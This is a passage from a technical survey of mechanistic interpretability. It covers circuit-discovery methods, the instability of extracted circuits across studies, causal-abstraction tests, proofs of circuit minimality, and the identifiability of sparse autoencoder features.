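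Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. They argue that self-repair comes from counterweights, which oppose the main component all the time. Suppose the main component adds 3 to the score of the right answer and a counterweight always subtracts a third of whatever that component adds, so that together they contribute 2. Removing the main component lowers the score by 2 rather than 3, because the counterweight then has nothing to subtract from. One point of the damage seems to have been repaired, although no new pathway has become active.

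A complete removal can't separate these accounts, so Ahmad and colleagues vary the signal gradually. Their scale λ is 1 in the clean run, −1 when the component takes its value from a matching prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 halfway between. They predict that a downstream unit's contribution follows a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the main component, and γ is negative for a counterweight. A backup that switches on would instead stay flat until the signal became weak enough, and then rise.

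Ahmad and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on true-or-false statements. Of the 81 downstream directions that the main components could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at intermediate values fairly well. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. They acknowledge that these tests don't exclude other smooth curves. They had also chosen the 81 directions for their connection to words about truth, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold elsewhere.

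*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates repair by heads that normally suppress the answer from repair by all other components. After researchers removed ten heads from the larger GPT-2 XL, the other components supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. The paper calls this 0.51 the backup response, but it is a net total across all the remaining heads and layers, so it could include the effects of unidentified components that also normally suppress the answer. Whether the repair comes from backup components or from those that normally suppress the answer, removing the name movers makes them look less important than they are.

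### Letting an algorithm choose the circuit

Testing components by hand is slow, so researchers have automated the search. They represent the transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and the blocks of ordinary units between them. An edge connects two nodes if the later one takes the earlier one's output as input. An algorithm then searches for a small set of edges that reproduces the behaviour. The common methods differ in how they treat the OR and AND networks and where they impose a size limit.

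ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the whole graph and tests one edge at a time. It replaces the signal on the edge with its corrupted value and removes the edge permanently if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. In the OR network, the algorithm drops A because B is enough. It then has to keep B, the only unit left. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A. In the AND network, it keeps both.

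Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects together from gradients. For an activation a and an output score m, the estimated effect of noising is

(a_corrupted − a_clean) × ∂m/∂a.

The algorithm keeps the edges with the largest scores. Computing the scores takes only a few runs of the model, however many edges there are. But the estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate. Suppose the OR network computes min(1, A + B). When both units are on, a small change in either has no effect, so both score 0. If the AND network computes relu(A + B − 1), each unit's estimated effect has size 1.

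EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. In the OR network, both units fall from 1 to 0 together, and the output starts to change once both are below 0.5. Averaging gives each unit an effect of size 0.5, so the method finds both. But the scores are the same in the AND network, so they don't show which rule a network follows.

Mask-based methods give each edge a number between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the signal intact and 0 replaces it. They adjust all the numbers together to minimise

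(difference from the full model's output) + λ × (sum of the mask values),

where λ sets the price of keeping an edge (and has nothing to do with Ahmad's scale). The second term is an L1 penalty. In the OR network, any two mask values that add up to 1 reproduce the output at the same price, which is the tie that L1 left between h1 and h2. Rounding (0.7, 0.3) then keeps A alone, and rounding (0.3, 0.7) keeps B alone.

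| Method | A OR B | A AND B | Where the size limit applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Keeps one, depending on the order | Keeps both | Threshold at each removal |
| EAP | Scores both 0 | Scores both 1 | Cut-off after scoring |
| EAP-IG | Scores both 0.5 | Scores both 0.5 | Cut-off after scoring |
| Learned mask | Total of 1, split arbitrarily | Keeps both if λ is small | Penalty during training, then rounding |

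The usual faithfulness score doesn't reveal the missing unit. Mueller and colleagues define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the output score, C is the circuit, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. For A alone in the OR network, f = (1 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 1, a perfect score. In real models, repeated ACDC runs on the same task return different circuits, as Makou and colleagues found.

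Measuring every edge's effect exactly doesn't solve the problem. Mueller and colleagues scored methods by how far their circuits' faithfulness was from 1 across a range of circuit sizes, so 0 is ideal. On the IOI task, exact patching of each edge scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. In Qwen-2.5, EAP-IG scored 0.02 and random circuits scored 0.72. They suggest that exact patching did poorly because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many. The second reason can't fully explain the result, since a mask-based method that evaluates many edges together wasn't the best either.

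In a chain of edges, the first component doesn't necessarily affect the last. Suppose that switching A off lowers B from 2 to 1, and that the output is on whenever B is above 0. Then A affects B, and B can affect the output, but switching A off never changes the output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* identifies this as a second general difficulty in interpreting interventions.

### Testing a proposed algorithm

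A circuit indicates which parts of the network matter but not what they compute. Causal abstraction addresses this by comparing the network with an algorithm that a researcher has written. The researcher also supplies an alignment map, a rule for which activations stand for which variable of the algorithm, then makes the same change in the network and the algorithm and compares their outputs.

Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with addition. The proposed algorithm adds the ones digits, stores whether there is a 1 to carry, and adds any carried 1 to the tens.

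1. Choose a base input, 17 + 25, and a source input, 30 + 47. The carry is 1 for the base and 0 for the source.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but set the carry to 0. It returns 32 instead of 42.
3. Run the network on the source and record the activations that supposedly hold the carry.
4. Run the network on the base with those activations swapped in, and check whether it also returns 32.

The swap in both systems is called an interchange intervention. If the network still returns 42 after the swap, the swapped activations had no effect on the answer. If it returns 77, they contained the whole sum from the source, not only the carry.

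Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of tests in which the two systems agree. For a set D of pairs (b, c), where b is the base and c is the source,

IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[ H(b, X ← X(c)) = N(b, Π ← Π(c)) ].

H is the algorithm and X is its variable. N is the network and Π is the set of activations aligned with X. The arrow means "replace with the value from the source", and 1[…] is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't.

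A high IIA rules out algorithms that predict different outputs for the tested swaps, so the choice of pairs matters a great deal. If the source were 38 + 14, which also has a carry of 1, the algorithm would predict no change, and activations with no role in addition would pass the test.

The variable may be spread over many units, so the alignment map often has to be learned. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions in the activations that give the highest IIA on training pairs. Researchers normally restrict it to simple maps such as rotations, because an unrestricted map can make almost any algorithm fit.

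DAS reached an average IIA of 54% for the carry across the layers of Llama-3.1 8B, and 65% in the best layer. In Gemma-2 2B the figures were 31% and 35%. These low scores may mean that the network doesn't carry the one, or that the researchers looked in the wrong place or used the wrong kind of map. DAS does much better on some other tasks, reaching 99% in Llama's best layer for a variable that holds the answer to multiple-choice science questions. All these percentages cover only inputs that the model answers correctly, so they leave its mistakes unexplained.

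### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues sort these methods by Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. Association concerns what occurs together, intervention concerns what changes when we alter something, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. The table gives their examples.

| Evidence | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
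|---|---|---|
| Association: a probe predicts sentiment from layer 12 with 92% accuracy | Sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12 | Layer 12 computes sentiment |
| Intervention: patching an attention head changes the answer to an IOI prompt | Altering this head changes the behaviour on the tested prompts | This head is the IOI mechanism |
| Counterfactual: in a run that answered "Paris", a different activation at layer 5 would have produced "Rome" | The claim holds for this run | Layer 5 encodes location |

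They classify interchange interventions as intervention evidence because interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures agreement across many pairs of inputs. Even evidence at the right level can be consistent with several explanations.

Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching isn't enough to support counterfactual claims, because a researcher also needs a causal model that specifies what stays fixed in the imagined case. That seems too strict for claims about raw activations. Ahmad and colleagues treat the network as a deterministic causal model whose only outside input is the prompt. On that view, rerunning the prompt with one activation changed shows exactly what the network would have produced. Joshi and colleagues' objection is stronger when the claim concerns a concept such as location, because the researcher must also show that the changed activations represent location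 and nothing else.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% used wording that could imply more than the method supports. The figure falls to 47% without phrases that may only be convention. Language models did most of the annotation and agreed only moderately on how strong each claim was, so the percentages are rough. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, 64%, and a typical one described a patching result as "the circuit".

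## Do different circuits in a language model mean different mechanisms?

Repeated searches of the same language model often return different circuits for the same task, although a paper that reports "the circuit" implies that there is only one. The model may have several ways of doing the task, or the searches may be finding different parts of a single mechanism.

By 2024 researchers already had reason to distrust circuit scores. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, re-examined published circuits for IOI and other tasks and found that small, reasonable changes in the ablation method often changed a circuit's faithfulness significantly. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treated a discovered circuit as a statistical estimate with its own variance. Makou and colleagues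 report that this study found gradient-based scores to vary widely from one input to another.

### Measuring overlap

Most studies compare circuits by their Jaccard overlap, the number of edges that both circuits contain divided by the number that at least one contains. If one circuit consists of edges 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another of edges 3, 4, 5 and 6, they share two edges out of six, so their overlap is 0.33, although each shares half its edges with the other. Circuits of very different sizes always have a low overlap, even when one contains the other. A circuit of 10 edges that lies entirely inside a circuit of 100 has an overlap with it of only 0.1.

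We also have to compare any overlap with chance. GPT-2 small's graph has 32,491 edges when drawn in one common way, and two random sets of 200 of them have an expected overlap of about 0.003. An overlap of 0.04 between circuits of that size is low, but it is more than ten times the overlap expected by chance. In other settings, chance alone produces a high overlap. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models to predict the next step in short logical proofs. Circuits extracted repeatedly from the same model had an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size had an overlap of 0.75 to 0.77.

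Sheng and Fu also found that the way software breaks ties can create overlap. They compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in two models, one of them trained with three-quarters of its weights held at zero. On problems that both models solved, the overlap was 0.67. However, many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by list order, which favoured the same positions in both models. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.03. Even the lower figure is weak evidence of different mechanisms, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 5 in one model may have the same function as head 9 in another.

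Even carefully measured overlap describes only structure. In the OR network, the circuit with A alone and the circuit with B alone do not overlap, but they give the same output on every ordinary input. To find functional differences, researchers have to run the circuits, for example to check whether a circuit extracted from one kind of input works on another, or whether two circuits fail on the same examples.

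### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Makou and colleagues ran such tests on a copying task. The model reads a sequence of random words in which the same five-word passage occurs twice, and it has to predict the word that followed the passage the first time. The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and got 75 circuits. The copying rule is the same for rare and common words, so there was little reason to expect different mechanisms.

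The circuits nevertheless looked specialised. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 between circuits from the same band and 0.366 between circuits from different bands. The gap was small but statistically reliable in all five models.

If the structural difference reflected specialisation, edges found only with rare words should mainly help with rare words. To test this, Makou and colleagues started with the edges that all five conditions shared and added the edges unique to one condition. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on that condition and by 0.733 on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 0.010. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the condition the edges came from. They call this mismatch between structure and function "phantom specialization".

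The edges shared by all five conditions could not do the task alone in the larger models. They recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. But the edges that appeared in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in the four models above 70 million parameters. We would expect this pattern if one mechanism had many interchangeable parts and each search kept a slightly different set.

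The team also swapped internal activations between runs on words from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94% of the time. This rate differed by no more than 0.4 percentage points between same-band and different-band swaps.

To check that these tests could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt told the model either to copy a word from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table. Six of the models learned both rules, and direct ablations confirmed that they used different components for each. In those models, circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at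 least in small models where the division between them is unusually clean.

One result is less consistent with the circuits being interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits extracted from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on the more common words, while circuits from the common bands reached only 72% on the rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the common-word circuits' edges. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement supports this explanation, because the rare-word circuits there were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models the common-word circuits transferred better. Still, the common-word circuits in the first experiment cannot fully replace the rare-word ones, since they fail on more than a quarter of the rare-word examples.

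A component that appears in two circuits may also compute different things in each. Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that in the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the same attention head kept its general role but carried different internal signals for different prompt templates.

### Keeping an edge or keeping a component

A circuit's score also depends on which connections the test leaves intact. Suppose component A sends signals to C, D and E, and the circuit includes only the edge from A to C. Edge-level evaluation keeps that edge and replaces the signals to D and E with corrupted values. Source-level evaluation keeps all three edges because A belongs to the circuit. Makou and colleagues report that most circuit studies use the source-level test.

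The choice affected the accuracy of the core of edges shared by all five conditions, which was 22 percentage points higher under source-level evaluation in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest. These figures are for the core rather than complete circuits, so they don't measure how much published scores are inflated. The problem is easy to miss because, when two circuits contain different edges from the same components, source-level evaluation restores all the missing edges and tests the same graph twice.

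### Circuits made to differ

To find circuits that differed, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 small for subgraphs that could perform IOI with every other edge set to zero, and added a penalty for reusing edges from earlier results. One pair of subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Both chose the right name on every prompt. Across twenty searches, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one result, and 11 appeared in all of them.

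Part of their explanation is that many different sets of edges can have almost the same total effect, if the effects of individual edges roughly add up. For example, edges with effects of 3 and 1 have the same total as two edges with effects of 2 each. Thirty edges have more than a billion subsets, so near-matches are common. The model's answer stays the same as long as the total stays on the same side of the decision boundary.

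Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms are active side by side in the normal model, but their measurements give some reason to doubt this. When they removed the first subgraph and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, even though the remaining network still contained 1,193 of the second subgraph's 1,289 edges. An independent second mechanism should have kept working, so either both subgraphs depended on some of the 96 edges they shared or the rest of the network interfered. The 11 edges common to all twenty subgraphs also achieved over 90% accuracy by themselves, which suggests that two circuits can overlap very little and still rely on the same small core.

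The researchers reduced those 11 edges to a chain of three that was 86.7% accurate. When they excluded all three from the search, they found no IOI circuit with more than 80% accuracy. But after they split the prompts by the order of the names, they found accurate circuits for each half that used none of the three edges. So whether a component seems indispensable can depend on how broadly the researcher defines the task. In the full model, removing any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two cut it to about 31%. Testing one edge at a time would have missed their importance, as it does with units A and B.

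The circuits also varied less when they had to reproduce more of the model's behaviour. With Edge Pruning, a mask-based method, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had an overlap of 0.06 when the circuits only had to favour the right name, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

### When analysts reach different conclusions

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, considered what unstable circuits would mean for regulation. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply technical documentation that covers "the general logic of the AI system". If a provider bases that description on a circuit, a second competent analyst ought to reach a compatible conclusion from the same model.

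To test this, Mahale varied seven choices: the discovery objective, the ablation method, the corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale applied all 15,840 combinations to IOI in GPT-2 small. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers dominated it and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. Only 7,561 combinations (47.7%) produced a claim, because no circuit met the threshold in the rest.

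The main measure is the flip rate, the proportion of pairs of combinations that produce different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where N is the number of combinations and n_c is the number that produce claim c. If six of ten analysts name the early layers and four name the late ones, 24 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, so F is 53%.

| Held fixed | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
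| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size also removed from the claim | 27.1% |

Mahale proposes that regulators accept a claim only if it holds across at least a set share of the defensible analyses. The loosest standard in the study required 80%, but the most common claim, a distributed circuit mainly in the early layers, held in only 41.1% of the analyses. The next most common, a sparse circuit mainly in the late layers, held in 28.5%.

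Mahale treats those two claims as contradictory, but both could be true, because a circuit of 10 late edges could lie inside a 10,000-edge circuit that spans the whole model. The 27.1% figure avoids this problem because it comes from comparing only circuits of the same size. Random circuits of matching sizes disagreed in 38.2% of pairs, so the searches recovered some stable information. Without controlling for size, the random circuits appeared more stable than the discovered ones, because every large random circuit produced the same claim.

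This is a single-author preprint on one model and one task. As of 12 August 2026, Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on a Pythia model. One of the four metrics lost almost none of its combinations and supplied 52% of the claims, while another lost 78% of its combinations, so the percentages in the table depend partly on which combinations were discarded.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

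Half of the pairs of circuits in Mahale's study had an overlap of 4% or less. On Makou and colleagues' account, such circuits might still perform the same computation. Mahale rejects that explanation because the circuits didn't succeed and fail on the same prompts. They agreed on 60.3% of prompts, which gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.015. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

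It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from two unrelated sets of answers.

A kappa near zero is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it seems. About a third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and at the least accurate size, circuits were right just 51% of the time. A circuit that fails on half the prompts hasn't captured the behaviour, so we can learn little from its failures about how the full model succeeds. The most accurate circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of prompts. They would agree on about 90% (0.95² + 0.05²) if their mistakes were unrelated, so their kappa was close to zero despite the high agreement.

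The same arithmetic applies to Makou and colleagues' circuits. In the four larger models, average accuracy was between 88% and 96%, and pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong in 78% to 93% of cases. If their mistakes were unrelated, this would happen in about 79% to 92% of cases. By kappa, these circuits might look almost as unrelated as Mahale's. The results appear to conflict partly because kappa depends on whether circuits make the same mistakes, whereas transfer tests measure whether they still work on other inputs.

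The studies also differed in what they varied. Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept the main search method and its settings fixed for each model. In the four larger models, every circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale kept the task fixed and changed the method, including the threshold that set how large a circuit could be. A closer comparison would test only the accurate circuits from Mahale's grid, both on new prompts and under each other's ablations.

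Makou and colleagues identify three possible reasons why extracted circuits differ: an unstable search, several small subgraphs that pass the same test, and independent pathways in the model itself. Only independent pathways would mean that the model has several mechanisms. Their evidence supports the first two explanations but doesn't settle the third. To show that the pathways are independent, researchers would need to remove the candidate circuits separately and together. Different circuits alone are not enough to infer different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three extractions and keeping the edges that most of them share. The resulting circuit is more reproducible, but not necessarily the only valid one.

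### What a proof of minimality settles

Another response is to look for the smallest circuit and prove that it is the smallest. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four meanings of "minimal" and illustrates them with a six-component network. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its components are 1. Component v1 equals the input x₂, while v2 and v3 both equal x₁. Components v4 and v5 are 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ, and v6 is always 0. Each pair of duplicates cancels out, so the output always equals x₂.

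| Type | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | v1 to v5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v1 |

Greedy searches such as ACDC can stop at a circuit that is minimal only in a weak sense. Hadad and colleagues prove that such a search reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding components can never make a faithful circuit unfaithful. The example doesn't meet this condition, because v1 alone is faithful but v1 with v2 is not.

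Requiring a circuit to be subset-minimal still leaves five candidates in this network. One is v1 alone, and the other four each pair v2 or v3 with v4 or v5. The smallest circuit, v1, is unique, but it omits components that affect the output. For example, flipping only v2 also flips the output. The network with A and B has no unique smallest circuit.

Proofs are more useful for checking that a circuit still matches the network when inputs change slightly. Ordinary faithfulness tests can miss such failures because they use a finite sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues use verification software to prove that a circuit's outputs stay within a chosen distance of the network's over a continuous range of inputs or replacement activations. On four image datasets, 9.5% to 46.5% of circuits found by sampling stayed within that distance throughout the input range, compared with all of the certified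 circuits. The certified circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 16 neurons instead of 13 for handwritten digits, but each search on that dataset took about ten minutes rather than a third of a second.

The experiments covered only vision models, and current verification software can't yet handle the largest networks. A proof also applies only to the chosen faithfulness test, so two of Mahale's hypothetical analysts could each prove their circuit minimal under their own ablation method and metric and still submit different claims.

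## How does a sparsity assumption pick one explanation?

Circuit searches build explanations from the network's own components, such as attention heads. But a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also describe activations in terms of features, which are properties the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". They usually assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and that only a few features are active on any one input. The second assumption, called sparsity, lets them choose one description from infinitely many.

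### More features than dimensions

A layer with 768 units produces activations in a 768-dimensional space, which has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions. If every feature had to be perpendicular to all the others, the layer could represent only 768 features. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than this by using directions that are not all perpendicular.

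*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses three features whose directions lie 120° apart in a plane. Suppose only one feature is active, with strength 1. To read a feature, we multiply the activation by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and add the products. This gives 1 for the active feature and −0.5 for each of the others. Relu turns the negative values into 0, so two numbers are enough to carry three features without error when only one is active.

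If two features are active with strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature appears at half its true strength. Superposition therefore works best when features are rarely active together. Dorrell (2026) acknowledges in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that it is still unsettled whether large language models store information this way.

### One activation and many codes

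Researchers write an activation x as

x = Dz,

where each column of D is a direction of length 1, and z lists how strongly each direction is active. D is the dictionary and z is the code. If x has N numbers and the dictionary has K directions, with K larger than N, there are more unknowns than equations. Once one code fits, infinitely many do.

For example, take the directions a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.707, 0.707), and the activation (1, 1). The activation equals a + b, and it also equals 1.414c. For any number t, it equals

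(1 − t)a + (1 − t)b + 1.414t·c.

| t | Code for a, b, c | L0 | L1 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.707) | 3 | 1.707 | 1 |
| 1 | (0, 0, 1.414) | 1 | 1.414 | 2 |

Both measures of sparsity pick c alone. The sum of squares picks the middle row, which uses all three directions.

The network may not use c at all. Suppose that a stands for "French", b for "legal text" and c for "French legal text", and that later layers use the first coordinate to choose a language and the second to choose a style. Then a + b describes the computation correctly. The activation is (1, 1) under either explanation, so the researcher has to examine the later layers or other inputs to discover that c is wrong.

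L0 and L1 can also give different results. The activation (1, 0.3) equals both a + 0.3b and 0.7a + 0.424c. Both codes use two directions, so L0 is 2 for both and doesn't separate them. L1 is 1.3 for the first and 1.124 for the second, so minimizing L1 again selects the code that uses c.

L1 favours c because it gives the shortest route to x. Each direction has length 1, so the L1 penalty on a code is the total distance travelled along its directions to reach x, and this distance is shortest when one direction points straight at x. Dorrell points out that if researchers can add directions without limit, the L1 objective has an optimal solution in which every data point has its own direction. Such a dictionary would only list the data and would explain nothing, so the limit on its size matters as much as the penalty.

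### How a sparse autoencoder finds a code

When the dictionary is known, finding the code is called sparse coding. The usual objective is

minimise ‖x − Dz‖ subject to ‖z‖₀ ≤ k,

where ‖x − Dz‖ is the distance between the activation and its reconstruction, and ‖z‖₀ is the code's L0. Trying every possibility is hopeless for a large dictionary. With 4,096 directions and k = 40, there are more than 10⁹⁶ sets to check.

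A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with a small network that computes a code in one step:

encoder: z = σ(W(x − b))

decoder: x̂ = Dz + b.

W holds the encoder's weights, b is a learned offset, and σ is a rule that sets most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is called a latent. Training adjusts W, D and b together on a large collection of activations to bring the reconstruction x̂ close to x. The two common variants enforce sparsity differently.

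In the L1 variant, σ is relu, and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where λ sets the price of activity. The directions must keep a length of 1. Otherwise training could double every direction and halve every latent, which would leave x̂ unchanged and halve the penalty. L1 also makes the latents too small. If λ is 0.2 and only c is active, the best value for the activation (1, 1) is 1.314, although an exact reconstruction needs 1.414.

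In the TopK variant, σ keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training then minimises the reconstruction error alone, which avoids the shrinkage. But the researcher has to choose k in advance, and a simple input normally gets as many active latents as a complicated one.

The encoder can miss a good code even when the decoder has the right directions. Suppose the encoder scores a, b and c by how well each lines up with the activation. For the activation (1, 0.3), the scores are 1, 0.3 and 0.919. TopK with k = 2 keeps a and c, and the decoder returns (1.65, 0.65). This reconstruction is poor because a and c overlap and the encoder counted their common part twice. Training can find better encoder weights, but the same weights must work for every input. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) therefore tried an encoder that revises its code over five steps in *Toward Identifiable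 Sparse Autoencoders*.

### When a sparse code is unique

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them, with coefficients that aren't all zero, adds up to zero. In the example, no two directions are linearly dependent, but a + b − 1.414c = 0, so the spark is 3.

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, state the classical uniqueness condition. If codes may use at most m directions, and

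spark(D) > 2m,

then no activation has two different codes. To see why, suppose z and z′ both reproduce x. Then D(z − z′) = 0. Each code has at most m non-zero entries, so their difference has at most 2m. That would give 2m or fewer dependent directions, which contradicts the condition.

With a spark of 3, m must be less than 1.5, so the guarantee covers only codes with one active direction. By this guarantee, 1.414c is the only one-direction code for (1, 1). We can't use it to determine whether the network used one direction or two, because the researcher assumed the limit of one.

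The guarantee can cover more active directions in larger spaces. Any 769 directions in 768 dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark can be as high as 769, and the guarantee could cover up to 384 active directions. Computing the spark is NP-hard, and no known method is fast enough for every large dictionary, so researchers rely on substitutes for it.

One substitute is coherence, written μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. (The cosine is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Codes are unique if

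m < ½(1 + 1/μ).

In the example μ is 0.707, so this condition again allows one active direction. The condition is much too strict for a typical SAE. If a dictionary has 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, μ must be at least 0.0325, so the condition covers at most 15 active directions. Nelson and colleagues used a dictionary of this size with 40 active latents, so it could not have met the condition however it was trained. Codes may still be unique in such a dictionary, because coherence measures only the pair of directions that overlap most.

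The restricted isometry property (RIP) looks at groups of directions instead of pairs. It requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z. When δ is small, different sparse codes can't produce nearly the same activation. Checking this for every group runs into the same enormous number of combinations.

### Learning the directions too

An SAE has to learn the dictionary and the codes together because it isn't given the network's true directions. In that case, the spark condition alone doesn't guarantee a unique explanation.

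Suppose a and b are always active together, in equal amounts. Every activation then lies along c, and no amount of data can show that there were two features. The theory therefore needs an assumption that features appear in varied combinations and at varied strengths. Wang and colleagues present a theorem that their training objective recovers the true dictionary under the spark condition, but they don't include an assumption of this kind, so two features that always occur together would be a counterexample.

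The number of latents in the dictionary also affects the explanation of the network. Take three activations, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and ignore the offset. With two latents, the exact non-negative fit with the lowest L1 total uses a and b. Its total is 4, and it describes the third activation as both features at once. With three latents, adding c lowers the total to 3.41, and the third activation becomes a feature of its own.

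More varied data can be evidence against c. The activation (1, 1) needs only c, but if each code could use only one direction, (1, 0.3), (1, 0.5) and (1, 0.9) would each need a new one. A finite dictionary can't include a direction for every possible mixture of a and b. This idea is behind a uniqueness theorem in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026).

The theorem assumes that every activation is exactly a non-negative combination of at most K directions from a true dictionary of M. It also assumes that no combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling, and that the data cover every set of K features thoroughly. Under these assumptions, no other well-behaved dictionary can reproduce all the activations with fewer than K active features per input, and no other dictionary can do so with the same M and K. A smaller dictionary must use at least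 2K features on some inputs. The theorem doesn't rule out a larger dictionary that uses K or more features, so it still allows adding c to a dictionary that already contains a and b.

### What the theorems about SAEs assume

Cui and colleagues prove that SAEs recover the true features when these are extremely sparse. In their model, each feature is inactive with probability S, independently of the others, and the result holds as S approaches 1. Two features are then almost never active together, so the interference from the three-direction example disappears. If the SAE has as many latents as there are features, the optimal SAE is unique except for the order of its latents.

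They show that features can shrink or vanish at ordinary levels of sparsity. In one of their examples, three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and true strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third features mostly cancel, which leaves the activation (0.5, 0.2). The SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which reconstructs the activation perfectly but gives the weakest feature the highest strength.

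The SAE in this analysis has no offset and no L1 penalty, and its encoder and decoder share their weights, so some of its failures might not occur in other designs. This failure would still occur, because the activation records only the difference between the second and third strengths, and no method could recover both strengths from that difference alone.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow several features to be active at once. They require that:

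- each input has only a small, bounded number of active features;
- features are reasonably strong when they appear;
- directions are nearly perpendicular;
- features rarely occur together.

The last condition requires that when one feature is present, any particular other feature is also present far less than 1/√n of the time, where n is the number of features. The value of 1/√n is 6.25% for 256 features and 0.1% for a million. A network with separate features for "Labrador" and "dog" would break this condition by a wide margin, because every text about Labradors is also about dogs.

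Any other decomposition that satisfies these conditions either closely matches the true directions or splits some of them into several parts. In simulations with 256 features, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached the threshold.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a simplified training algorithm finds the features, at least when their directions are random and their frequencies are fairly balanced. Most identifiability theorems describe only the best possible solution, without establishing whether training reaches it. The proof assumes that latents learn independently, so it requires enough of them for at least one to start close to each feature. By their approximation, 384 features with three active per input would require 384 million latents if each latent fired on 1% of inputs. Their simulations used at most three times as many latents as features, because in practice latents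 avoid duplicating one another.

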